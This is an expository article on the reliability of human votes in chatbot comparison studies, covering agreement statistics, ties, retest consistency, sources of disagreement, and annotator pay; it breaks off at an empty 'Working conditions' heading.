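# Reliability of human annotators in chatbot comparison studies: pay, time per comparison and majority voting

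## How chatbot comparison studies work and how agreement is measured

A chatbot comparison study measures which chatbot people prefer. Researchers show an annotator a prompt and two answers from different chatbots, and ask which answer is better. The annotator may be a crowd worker, a student, an expert or an unpaid visitor to a website. The prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice make up one comparison, and the choice is called a vote. The method suits chatbots because many requests, such as for a travel post or a plain explanation of inflation, have no single correct answer that a program could check. Its weakness is that annotators differ in taste, skill and care, and two people given the same prompt and answers often choose differently.

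Much of today's practice goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which described two ways of collecting votes. MT-Bench is a fixed set of 80 questions, and 58 annotators, mostly graduate students, judged the answers. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website where visitors put their own prompts to two chatbots at once. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported over 240,000 votes on the site, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put the total at more than 10 million. Researchers still copy the 2023 design. *DSArena* (2026) applies blind voting to whole data-analysis reports, following earlier arenas for computer code and for questions about scientific literature.

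### From prompt to win rate

A comparison study first needs prompts. For MT-Bench, researchers wrote ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, math and coding, and gave every question a follow-up. In one, the chatbot has to write a blog post about a trip to Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Because the questions are fixed, many annotators can judge the same comparison. On Arena, visitors write their own prompts, so the votes cover what people actually ask, but only one person votes on each comparison. Testing the reliability of a vote therefore requires a second judge afterwards.

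Both chatbots then answer the prompt, though sometimes one returns nothing. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in which language models rank one another's answers, excludes such cases and acknowledges that this may bias the selection, since a chatbot's failures are not counted.

Next the researchers hide the chatbots' names so that annotators judge the answers rather than the brands. Arena reveals the names right after the vote, and only votes cast before then count toward the rankings, according to its *FAQ*. Chatbots can also be recognized by their formatting habits, which *A Consensus-Based Framework* removes where possible. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) instead shows annotators the raw text, including formatting marks, and asks them to judge content over presentation.

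The order of the answers can also affect votes. Zheng and colleagues cite older research on position bias in human choices, and they found the same bias in language models. When they swapped two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. The usual remedy is to randomize the order for each comparison. Individual votes can still be biased, but the bias is spread evenly over both chatbots and roughly cancels in a large total. Position bias can still distort measured agreement, since two annotators who both lean toward the first answer will agree too often if they see the same order and too rarely if they see opposite orders.

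The annotator then votes, and the options vary by study. MT-Bench let annotators choose the first answer, the second or a tie, and asked them to use the tie button sparingly. Its instructions listed qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and told annotators to ignore the order and length of the answers. Arena's early interface also had a "both are bad" button. *HAL* (2026), a study of how much chatbots seem like humans in conversation, had participants talk with both chatbots and then choose on a five-point scale from "Certainly A" to "Certainly B".

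Some studies pay for one vote on most comparisons and a second vote on a sample, purely to measure agreement. *PresenceBench* (2026) collected a second vote on 20% of its comparisons. When a comparison has several votes, researchers can use a majority label, which treats the most common choice as correct, or count every vote separately. *EmoStance* (2026), which compares empathetic replies, keeps the individual votes on the grounds that different annotators can reasonably prefer different replies.

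The last step is to calculate the win rate, the share of comparisons that a chatbot wins against an opponent. The result depends on how researchers treat ties. Suppose a chatbot wins 50 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 20. Its win rate is 62.5% if the researchers drop the ties, 60% if they count each tie as half a win, and 50% if they keep the ties in the total as non-wins. *EmoStance* drops ties, as does *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), which reports the tie rate separately. For more than two chatbots, Zheng and colleagues average each one's win rates over all its opponents, while Arena fits a Bradley–Terry rating, a measure of strength similar to the Elo rating in chess.

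### What the votes are for

The votes are best known for their use in ranking chatbots. Arena publishes a leaderboard and, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes. One careless vote therefore has little effect on a model's rank.

Developers also use human choices to train models to produce the kind of answer people preferred. Arena's *How It Works* says the company shares some visitor feedback with developers for this purpose. Models trained on this feedback also learn from mistaken votes.

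A third group of researchers uses votes to check an LLM judge, a language model that picks the better answer in place of a person. LLM judges are fast and cheap, and the standard test is how often their choices match human votes. Zheng and colleagues gathered about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench largely to run that test. Each human vote is treated as the correct answer, so the judge is marked wrong whenever it disagrees with an annotator's mistake or unusual preference. Disagreement among annotators affects this use of votes more than the other two.

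### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two judges make the same choice. When there are more than two annotators, Zheng and colleagues define it as the probability that two different annotators, picked at random, agree on a randomly picked question.

If three annotators vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the agreement rate is one third. An outside judge who chose A would match a randomly picked annotator two thirds of the time. Zheng and colleagues point out that an LLM judge can therefore agree with a group of people more often than those people agree with each other.

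A raw agreement rate is hard to read without knowing what guesswork would produce. Two annotators who flip coins between two answers agree half the time. If one chatbot is much stronger and both annotators pick it 90% of the time without reading anything, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of comparisons. Chance-corrected measures subtract this expected agreement:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

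The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

Three versions are common, and they differ mainly in how they estimate chance:

- Cohen's kappa compares two annotators. As *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) sets out, it multiplies the shares of votes that the two annotators gave to each option, and adds up the products.
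- Fleiss's kappa takes any number of annotators, provided that every comparison has the same number of votes. It pools all votes before working out the shares, so different people may judge different comparisons.
- Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement: it is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It copes with missing votes, adjusts for small samples, and on a graded scale can treat a near miss as milder than a direct contradiction.

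### Ten comparisons by hand

In this invented example, three annotators judge ten comparisons. "A" always means the first chatbot's answer, wherever it stood on the screen.

| Comparison | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Agreeing pairs (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 3 |
| 2 | A | A | A | 3 |
| 3 | A | A | A | 3 |
| 4 | B | B | B | 3 |
| 5 | B | B | B | 3 |
| 6 | A | A | B | 1 |
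| 7 | A | B | A | 1 |
| 8 | B | B | A | 1 |
| 9 | A | A | tie | 1 |
| 10 | tie | B | A | 0 |

Of the 30 pairs, 19 agree, so the observed agreement is 63%. Fleiss's kappa also uses the vote totals, which are 17 for A, 11 for B and 2 ties. Two votes drawn at random with these shares would match with probability (17/30)² + (11/30)² + (2/30)² = 0.46. Kappa is then (0.63 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or about 0.32. Krippendorff's alpha, which adjusts for small samples, is 0.34.

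Cohen's kappa varies widely between pairs of annotators, which the pooled figures hide. It is 0.64 for annotators 1 and 2, 0.26 for annotators 1 and 3, and 0.09 for annotators 2 and 3. Most of the disagreement comes from annotator 3, who may be careless or may want something different from an answer. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

A kappa of 0.32 falls short of the customary cut-offs given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), where values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong. These cut-offs are only conventions, and *Counting on Consensus* (2026) treats agreement as an indicator that depends on context, not an absolute measure of quality. One reason is that kappa depends on how evenly the votes are split. Suppose two annotators agree on 90 of 100 comparisons. If each of them splits their votes evenly between the two options, expected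 agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If each of them gives one option 90% of their votes, expected agreement is 82% and kappa falls to 0.44. The same 100 comparisons can produce both values. When one chatbot wins 90% of the time but its answers appear on the left and right equally often, kappa is 0.44 if the researchers record votes by chatbot and about 0.80 if they record them by position. A kappa is much easier to interpret when researchers also report the raw agreement rate and each option's share of the votes.

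### What ties do to the scale

Two judges who choose at random among A, B and a tie agree about 33% of the time. Without the tie option, they agree 50% of the time. An agreement rate of 60% is about 27 points above chance in the first setup but only 10 points above chance in the second, so rates from the two setups are not directly comparable.

In the ten comparisons above, dropping the two tie votes leaves 26 pairs, of which 19 agree, so agreement rises from 63% to 73%. In MT-Bench, human agreement on the first question of each conversation similarly rises from 63% with ties counted to 81% without them. Chance explains only part of this gap, because correcting for expected agreement of 33% and 50% still gives different values, about 0.45 and 0.62. The rest is probably because ties tend to fall on close comparisons, so dropping them also removes many of the hard cases.

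The 33% figure is calculated as if annotators used all three options equally often, which is only sometimes close to true. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that 18.7% of Arena votes between May 2023 and August 2024 were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". If the remaining votes split evenly between the two answers, two people choosing randomly among the four buttons at these rates would agree 27% of the time. Counting "both are bad" votes as ties, as Zheng and colleagues did when they trained a small judge on Arena votes, brings the figure back to 33%.

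Merging the two buttons has a drawback, because they record different judgments. A "both are bad" vote depends on the voter's own standard for an acceptable answer, which can change over time. Chen and colleagues followed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Voters' standard for an acceptable answer rose over those months while their choices between two answers held steady, so "both are bad" votes from 2023 and 2024 do not mean the same thing.

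### Reliability and validity

Everything so far concerns reliability, which is whether annotators make the same choices. Validity is whether those choices measure what the study is meant to measure. If annotators always picked the longer response, they would agree on every comparison and their kappa would be 1, but a study meant to measure helpfulness would have measured length instead.

*Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can happen among careful people. Six pairs of researchers received the same chatbot replies and the same one-line definitions of three qualities: appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Each pair rated replies on a five-point scale, met for 30 minutes to settle their differences, and rated again. The target was an average Cohen's kappa of 0.7. Two pairs could return to the same replies until they reached the target,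 and both did. The other four moved on to new replies after each meeting, and none reached it.

The two successful pairs had agreed on different criteria for information content. One pair judged how specific a reply was, and the other judged whether it was correct and how many sentences it had. Agreement was higher within each pair than between the two pairs. The paper's title comes from an analogy with two countries that have built up separate bodies of case law. The gap was smaller for appropriateness, since all six pairs had started from much the same idea of a reply that makes sense in context.

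Crowd workers then applied the written guidelines to 400 replies. To qualify, they had to reach a kappa above 0.7 with the researchers in a trial, but they agreed with one another far less. Under the guidelines of the four pairs that missed the target, average kappa for humanlikeness was 0.37 among workers with the same guideline and 0.22 among workers with different ones. For appropriateness, the averages were 0.42 and 0.38 respectively. The pattern has exceptions, the groups were very small, and the researchers who took part were also the paper's authors. Participants also scored single replies instead of choosing between two. The same problem still applies to comparisons, because annotators who talk through their disagreements may be settling on a rule that another team would not recognize. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier study of text summaries in which crowd workers agreed reasonably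 well among themselves, experts agreed well among themselves, and the two sets of ratings were unrelated.

Researchers can also raise agreement by asking an easier question. The two raters in *PresenceBench* agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (0.96 on Gwet's AC2, another chance-corrected scale), but much less on which of two answers was better (0.55). A study that reported only the first number would look very reliable, but correctness is only one part of what makes people prefer an answer.

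## How often people agree on the better answer

Two people who judge the same pair of chatbot answers agree more often than they would by chance, but they often disagree. The best-known figures, from MT-Bench, are 63% agreement with ties counted and 81% without. Later studies with a tie option have reported rates from 44% to about 80%. Studies differ in their questions, how they treat ties and which votes they discard, so a rate is hard to interpret without those details.

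### The MT-Bench study

Zheng and colleagues collected answers to the 80 two-part questions from six chatbots, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained to follow instructions. Six chatbots make 15 pairs, which gave 1,200 possible comparisons for the opening questions and another 1,200 for the follow-ups. Each of the 58 annotators judged at least 20 conversations, voting separately on the opening and follow-up answers in each. Annotators could skip up to five questions if they felt unsure, and they could read a reference solution for some math and reasoning questions. Both options probably raised agreement, since skipping removed some hard comparisons and the reference solutions showed annotators which answer was correct.

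When an annotator's vote differed from GPT-4's verdict, the voting website displayed GPT-4's reasoning and asked whether it was reasonable. Annotators found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Any changed votes would have increased annotators' agreement with one another as well as with GPT-4. Their willingness to change also suggests that they were unsure of many of their votes, although people can abandon a correct choice after reading a fluent argument.

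The annotators cast about 3,000 votes in all, so many comparisons received only one vote or none. Comparisons with several votes supplied 721 pairs of votes for the opening questions and 707 for the follow-ups. The published agreement rates imply roughly this breakdown:

| How the two annotators voted | Opening question | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 388 (54%) | 389 (55%) |
| Both chose a tie | 66 (9%) | 85 (12%) |
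| One chose a winner, the other a tie | 176 (24%) | 148 (21%) |
| Opposite winners | 91 (13%) | 85 (12%) |

The first two rows add up to the agreement rates with ties, 63% for the opening questions and 67% for the follow-ups. The rates without ties, 81% and 82%, use only the pairs in which both annotators picked a winner. This excludes about a third of the pairs, leaving 479 of 721 for the opening questions and 474 of 707 for the follow-ups.

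Annotators picked opposite winners in only about one pair in eight. In about two thirds of the disagreements, one person picked a winner and the other called it a tie. The instructions did not say how small a difference should count as a tie, so two people with the same opinion of both answers could still vote differently.

With 721 pairs, sampling error alone is about 3.5 percentage points either way. The true margin is wider because one annotator contributes to many pairs. The gap between 63% and 67% could easily be due to chance.

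### A similar result from Mechanical Turk

In 2023, the developers of the Guanaco chatbots recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare chatbots' answers to 80 prompts from an earlier evaluation of another chatbot, Vicuna. For each pair of answers, three people voted for the better one or a tie. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.42, and it was lower when both chatbots were strong. The developers also compared answers from ChatGPT and the largest Guanaco model themselves, and disagreed with one another about many of them.

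The two studies found nearly the same level of agreement when measured on a common scale, though researchers often read one as good news and the other as bad. Zheng and colleagues presented 81% as a high standard that GPT-4 had matched, which supported using it as a judge in place of people. Guanaco's developers took their kappa of 0.42 as a sign of the limits of human evaluation. If chance agreement is 33%, MT-Bench's 63% is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.45. The breakdown above implies that only about 21% of the votes were ties, which raises chance agreement to about 35% and lowers kappa to about 0.43. Conversely, a kappa of 0.42 corresponds to about 61% agreement if chance agreement is 33%.

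The two studies used different questions and chatbots, and MT-Bench included some very uneven pairs, such as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B, on which almost anyone would agree. The matching agreement rates therefore do not show that Mechanical Turk workers are as careful as graduate students.

Later papers have used the MT-Bench rates as a general standard for agreement. *MindTailor* (2026), which tests a system for emotional support, still compares the agreement between its judges with 63% and 81%. Those rates come mostly from graduate students judging 2023 chatbots on general questions, and people may not agree equally often about emotional support.

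### Figures from later studies

Some recent figures are much higher. In *TaP* (2025), which uses language models to produce training data, human annotators compared 300 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, and agreed almost 80% of the time. If chance agreement is 33%, that is a kappa of about 0.70. Agreement could be this high because the annotators were careful or because the comparisons were easy.

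*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 over 40,476 comparisons, and more than 0.8 in every part of the dataset. Specialists judged the comparisons in science, programming and languages other than English. Weighted kappa suits votes that record how much better an answer is, because it penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size. A four-step disagreement on the scale therefore counts 16 times as much as a one-step disagreement. Annotators who agree on the winner but differ on the margin still score well, whereas an unweighted kappa would treat every mismatch as a complete disagreement.

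Selecting votes can also raise the agreement figure. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the same series, up to five people rated each answer, and the researchers kept only the three ratings that agreed most. They also removed annotators who often disagreed with others. Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. Some of the discarded ratings were surely careless, but this kind of selection would raise agreement even if every rating were random. If five people chose between two answers by flipping coins, at least three votes would match, so keeping the three that agree most would always give perfect agreement. A five-point rating scale weakens this effect but does not remove it.

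*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the unfiltered HelpSteer2 ratings and treated the answer each annotator rated more helpful as that annotator's choice. The weighted kappa for these choices was 0.389. In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons with four votes each, it was 0.268. Taken alone, the filtered HelpSteer2 figure makes agreement look much higher than it was.

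*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), in which people compared AI-generated research ideas, is at the low end. Two annotators made exactly the same choice 44% of the time (95% confidence interval: 30% to 58%). They avoided picking opposite winners 90% of the time, so most of their disagreements involved a tie. The corresponding figure for the opening questions in MT-Bench is 87%. The 90% is about 12 percentage points above the 78% expected if two people chose at random among three options.

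UPHELD, a dataset from the freelance marketplace Upwork, contains ratings of similarity and reasonableness rather than votes for the better answer. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, hired professional writers to write dialogues between two people, then had language models supply alternative next lines. Five annotators compared each alternative with the writer's own line, rating how similar the two were in content and in style, and whether the alternative was a reasonable way to continue. Average Cohen's kappa over the dataset's 153,578 labels was 0.33, and all five annotators agreed on about 25% of items.

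Unanimity falls as a study adds annotators, even if the annotators are no less reliable, so a unanimity rate of 25% and an agreement rate of 63% between pairs of annotators can describe the same votes. For example, if each person has a 76% chance of choosing the more popular of two options on every comparison, two people agree 64% of the time, while five people all agree only 25% of the time.

### Asking the same person twice

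An agreement rate counts all disagreements alike, whatever their cause. Two people may disagree because the answers are about equally good, their tastes differ, one of them lacks the knowledge to judge, they understood the instructions differently, or one was not paying attention. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts such causes into those that lie in the material, the task and the annotator, and notes that they interact.

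Asking the same person to judge the same comparison again a few days later separates some of the reasons annotators disagree. The person's tastes, knowledge and understanding of the instructions should change little in that time, so a different choice is more likely to come from a close comparison, a lapse of attention or the lack of a settled preference.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often people repeated their own earlier choices. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. The same chatbot wrote both answers, one with access to personal details about the participant and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. In the rest, they switched sides or said the answers were about the same. Someone who chose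 at random, and called a tie as often as participants did in the main study, would have repeated the earlier choice about 41% of the time.

In MT-Bench, when one annotator picked a winner on an opening question, a second annotator picked the same winner about 68% of the time. Participants in the repeat test, a separate study, agreed with themselves about as often. The exact match is a coincidence, because the repeat test was small (its 68% could plausibly be anything from 57% to 79%) and had none of MT-Bench's very uneven pairs. Even so, some disagreement between people may not be a difference of opinion. Two people with identical tastes who were each as changeable as the repeat-test participants would agree with each other only about 68% of the time.

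*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) suggests that people are more consistent when they describe answers than when they choose between them. Annotators rated how similar two answers were, and their ratings were highly stable when they saw some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Different annotators' ratings of overall similarity were within one point of each other on a five-point scale in 78% of cases, compared with 52% for random ratings. Rating similarity was simpler than choosing the better answer because annotators did not have to weigh accuracy against length or tone.

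Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions even when they have no real opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the human feedback that developers use to train chatbots. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot replies, they found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of those pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a routine reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

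They then classified the 44 cases in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were identical but the scores were at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real preference, as with the greeting. In another 14, they thought the person had made up a preference on the spot. For instance, one annotator gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive. Only four cases looked like confusion or careless reading. The classification depends on the researchers' judgment, since nobody can tell from a score of 10 for a greeting whether the person had no opinion or was not paying attention. A 100-point scale also allows more variation than a choice between two answers, so the rate of inconsistency does not apply to comparisons.

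### Close comparisons

People agree most when one answer is clearly better. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 matched human votes about 70% of the time when two chatbots had similar win rates and nearly 100% of the time when the gap was largest. These rates measure agreement between GPT-4 and people, but GPT-4 could match nearly every human vote only if people nearly always voted alike. Guanaco's developers also found that people agreed less when comparing two strong chatbots.

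The repeat test showed a similar pattern. Participants who had first called an answer "much better" chose it again 74% of the time, against 59% for "slightly better". These figures come from only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers still dropped the slight preferences before testing their model, which made the data cleaner but removed the comparisons people find hardest to decide.

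While designing UPHELD, Subasic and colleagues ran a pilot that asked annotators which of two continuations was more reasonable. Annotators struggled to rank two lines that both made sense, and the researchers concluded that forcing a choice added noise and lowered agreement. They switched to asking whether a single line was reasonable. That question is easier to answer consistently, but nearly every modern chatbot passes it, so it is a poor measure of which one people prefer.

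### Different tastes

Zhang and colleagues found that annotators sometimes strongly preferred opposite answers, which suggests that not every disagreement comes from a close comparison. This happened in 11% of comparisons in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Under a broader definition, which counted any disagreement about the winner unless everyone's preference was slight, the shares were 39% and 24%.

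To find out why, the researchers read 100 divided comparisons from each dataset and drew up a list of causes. Three of them then classified 50 more from each, and agreed with one another moderately well (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). A comparison could have several causes. Leaving aside refusals, the shares were:

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
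| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| A prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

Differences in length were the most common source of disagreement. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Someone who wants to think the purchase through may prefer the longer answer, while someone already in a shop may prefer the shorter one. Other disagreements came from ambiguous prompts. When asked to pretend to be a database server, one chatbot described itself as a server and another displayed a command prompt, and the user could have wanted either. Annotators in MultiPref also often disagreed about which of two refusals was better, but refusals rarely appeared in HelpSteer2.

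Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not annotators' errors. Their evidence shows that a sensible person could have chosen either answer in most of these comparisons, but it is weaker evidence of why the annotators voted as they did. Careless votes can't be detected from the answers themselves, and almost any two answers differ in length, so a disagreement caused by random clicking could be listed in the table as one about length. The sample also left out comparisons in which every annotator had only a slight preference, where the obvious explanation for disagreement would be that the two answers were about equally good.

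The repeat test fills part of this gap. Its participants judged answers to their own questions, for their own use, and about a third of their choices still changed within three days. The lasting differences in taste that can make people disagree with each other don't explain why one person's choice changes.

### Missing expertise

An annotator who cannot spot an error may choose a wrong answer that sounds confident. Zhang and colleagues examined comparisons that split annotators and found that errors played a part in 14% to 24% of them. They note that annotators can miss an error or disagree about how much it matters.

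In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups compared pairs of answers to questions on general knowledge, logic, mathematics and other subjects, and could declare a tie. Trained, highly educated staff made the same choice as an AI judge 64% of the time. People hired from the general public did so 44% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. The AI's choices are not a test of correctness, and training may have taught the staff to value the same features of an answer as the AI without making them better at finding errors.

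Finch, Finch and Choi (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, compared the judgments of chatbot developers, students and crowd workers. Each group read pairs of 30-turn conversations with older chatbots and picked the one with the better chatbot performance. On overall quality, Krippendorff's alpha was 1.00 among developers, 0.47 among crowd workers and −0.15 among students who had not taken part in the conversations. These figures are based on only 11, 54 and 19 items judged by two people, respectively. Only three developers took part, all from the same university chatbot project. They may have agreed because they had learned the same standards at work, much as the pairs of researchers studied by Lee and colleagues developed private rules.

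Developers and crowd workers agreed little on overall quality (alpha was only 0.22), and developers saw much larger differences between the chatbots than the other groups did. Finch and colleagues advise against using developers to predict how ordinary people would judge a chatbot. Expertise is most useful where an answer can be wrong, as with computer code or mathematics. When experts agree about a travel post, they may just share a taste that readers do not.

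Some of MT-Bench's designers also voted, which provides a small check on whether knowing the benchmark well increases agreement. With ties counted, they agreed with one another on the opening questions 69% of the time, based on 49 pairs of votes, and with the other annotators 65% of the time. Neither figure is clearly different from 63%, so familiarity made little difference, although the other annotators were already fairly skilled.

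### Unclear instructions

MT-Bench's instructions listed the qualities of a good answer but gave no guidance on how to weigh them. When one answer is more accurate and the other more creative, an annotator has to decide which quality matters more. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that even a word like "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third.

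Repeat tests cannot detect that an annotator has misunderstood the instructions. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same votes every time and look reliable. From the votes alone, their disagreement with other annotators also looks like a difference in taste. Researchers can fix a misunderstanding by rewriting the instructions, but if people want different things from an answer, clearer wording only makes them apply a standard they do not hold.

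More specific guidance seems to change what annotators attend to. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) told annotators to judge the substance of an answer and asked them to explain their choices. A language model then sorted the explanations, and only 5.9% mentioned matters of style, such as politeness or persuasiveness. The figure is low partly because it excludes remarks on length and complexity, which the paper tracked separately. People also do not always know what swayed them, and annotators who have just been told to disregard style have a reason not to mention it.

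### Inattention

Some votes are careless. In the main part of the memory study, the researchers discarded 151 of 972 votes (16%) because an answer pair was incomplete, or because the participant failed an attention check or otherwise seemed to behave abnormally.

A simple calculation gives a rough limit on how much disagreement inattention can explain. It assumes that attentive annotators always agree and that the others pick at random among the first answer, the second answer and a tie. If 10% of votes are random, two annotators still agree 87% of the time. Agreement falls to MT-Bench's 63% only if a third of all votes are random. That is hard to believe of MT-Bench's 58 annotators, who were mostly graduate students and could skip questions, so most of their disagreement probably had other causes. A high share of random votes is easier to imagine in an anonymous online workforce, so inattention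 could explain more of the disagreement there.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue against inattention as an explanation for their findings, because the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items, and varied with the wording and content of the prompt. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, they compared each person's ratings of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 17% of cases. But a person can pass an occasional check and still skim a long technical prompt, so their argument weakens the inattention explanation without ruling it out.

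Careless or unsettled votes tend to cancel out in a large sample if they are random, but those in PluriHarms may not be. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Part of the gap may come from the scale, since someone who rates most prompts near the top has little room to be inconsistent. But if inconsistent annotators do lean one way, adding more of them will not remove the bias.

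### Whether agreement has fallen as chatbots improved

There is good reason to expect agreement to decline as chatbots improve, because people agree less when two answers are close in quality, and a comparison between two excellent chatbots contains fewer obvious mistakes than one between GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B. However, agreement should depend on the gap in quality between the chatbots rather than on how good they are. A 2026 study that compares a leading model with a weak one could find as much agreement as MT-Bench did, or more.

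The published figures do not show whether agreement has changed over time, because differences between years mainly reflect changes in method. Between 2023 and 2026, agreement rates with a tie option went from 63% for general questions to nearly 80% for training data and then to 44% for research ideas. The kappas range from 0.27 to 0.89, and differences in scale, weighting and filtering could account for much of that range.

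Two studies hold more of these things constant, and neither found a decline. In UPHELD, annotators agreed about equally often for all the language models tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. But they compared each model's line with a human writer's, so the study does not show how often annotators agree when comparing two strong models. Chen and colleagues found that when two unchanged models were compared on Arena, the stronger model's share of decisive votes held steady during 2024. If voters had become more erratic, that share should have drifted toward half. This result covers only one year of voters and does not show whether newer pairs of models are harder to tell apart.

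A direct test of whether agreement has fallen would have the same annotators, under the same instructions, compare answers from pairs of 2023 chatbots and pairs of 2026 chatbots. Some pairs from each year would have similar gaps in win rate, to show whether better answers are inherently harder to judge. Other pairs would consist of each year's leading chatbots, to show whether people now agree less about the comparisons that matter most for a leaderboard.

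## Pay, recruitment and screening

Researchers decide whom to recruit, how to pay them and whose votes to discard. These decisions affect how carefully annotators read and whose tastes the final labels represent. Pay in chatbot comparison studies has ranged from nothing to about $35 an hour. Experiments on other kinds of online work suggest that higher pay increases the amount of work people do but only sometimes improves its quality.

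### What annotators earn

Zheng and colleagues paid MT-Bench annotators $20 to judge 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. This came to $1 per conversation, or 50 cents for each of the two votes on it. Chatbot Arena did not pay its voters or require them to register.

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, used language models to imitate human votes and hired workers on Mechanical Turk to check the imitation. The workers earned 25 cents per comparison and a median of $21 an hour. The researchers had aimed for an average of $15, assuming a comparison would take about a minute, so the workers evidently went faster than expected. Collecting votes on one chatbot's answers to 805 prompts cost $242, or 30 cents per vote. The 5 cents above the workers' pay matches the 20% fee that Mechanical Turk charges on some jobs. A simulated vote cost just over 1 cent.

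Twenty-one workers on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, earned $15 an hour for judging 600 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Each comparison received three to five votes.

Some newer pay figures come from related kinds of annotation. Prolific workers checked ratings of evidence in legal cases for *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) and matched quotes to themes for *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers and local students decided whether "they" was singular or plural. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2023) is older but gives a detailed account of screening people to rate summaries.

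| Source | Annotators and task | Per item | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, MT-Bench | Mostly graduate students comparing chatbot answers | $1 per conversation (two votes) | about $35 |
| Zheng and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | Website visitors comparing chatbot answers | $0 | $0 |
| Dubois and colleagues | Mechanical Turk workers comparing chatbot answers | $0.25 | $21 (median) |
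| Chatbot Arena sample | Prolific workers comparing chatbot answers | – | $15 |
| *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* | Prolific workers checking ratings of legal evidence | about $3 per 11-minute task | $16 |
| *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* | Prolific workers labeling quotes | – | $12 |
| *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* | Crowd workers interpreting pronouns | $0.41 (cost to researchers) | – |
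| *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* | Local students interpreting pronouns | $0.69 (cost to researchers) | – |
| Zhang, Mille and colleagues | Mechanical Turk workers taking an entry test | $1 per test | $2 |
| Zhang, Mille and colleagues | Mechanical Turk workers rating summaries | $0.75 per four summaries | $7.50 |

Hourly pay calculated from a piece rate rises when researchers pay more per comparison, but also when annotators rush. The $21 an hour in AlpacaFarm is therefore weak evidence of generous pay. The table also cannot show whether higher pay led to better votes, because the studies differed in their annotators, questions and screening as well.

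### Working conditions

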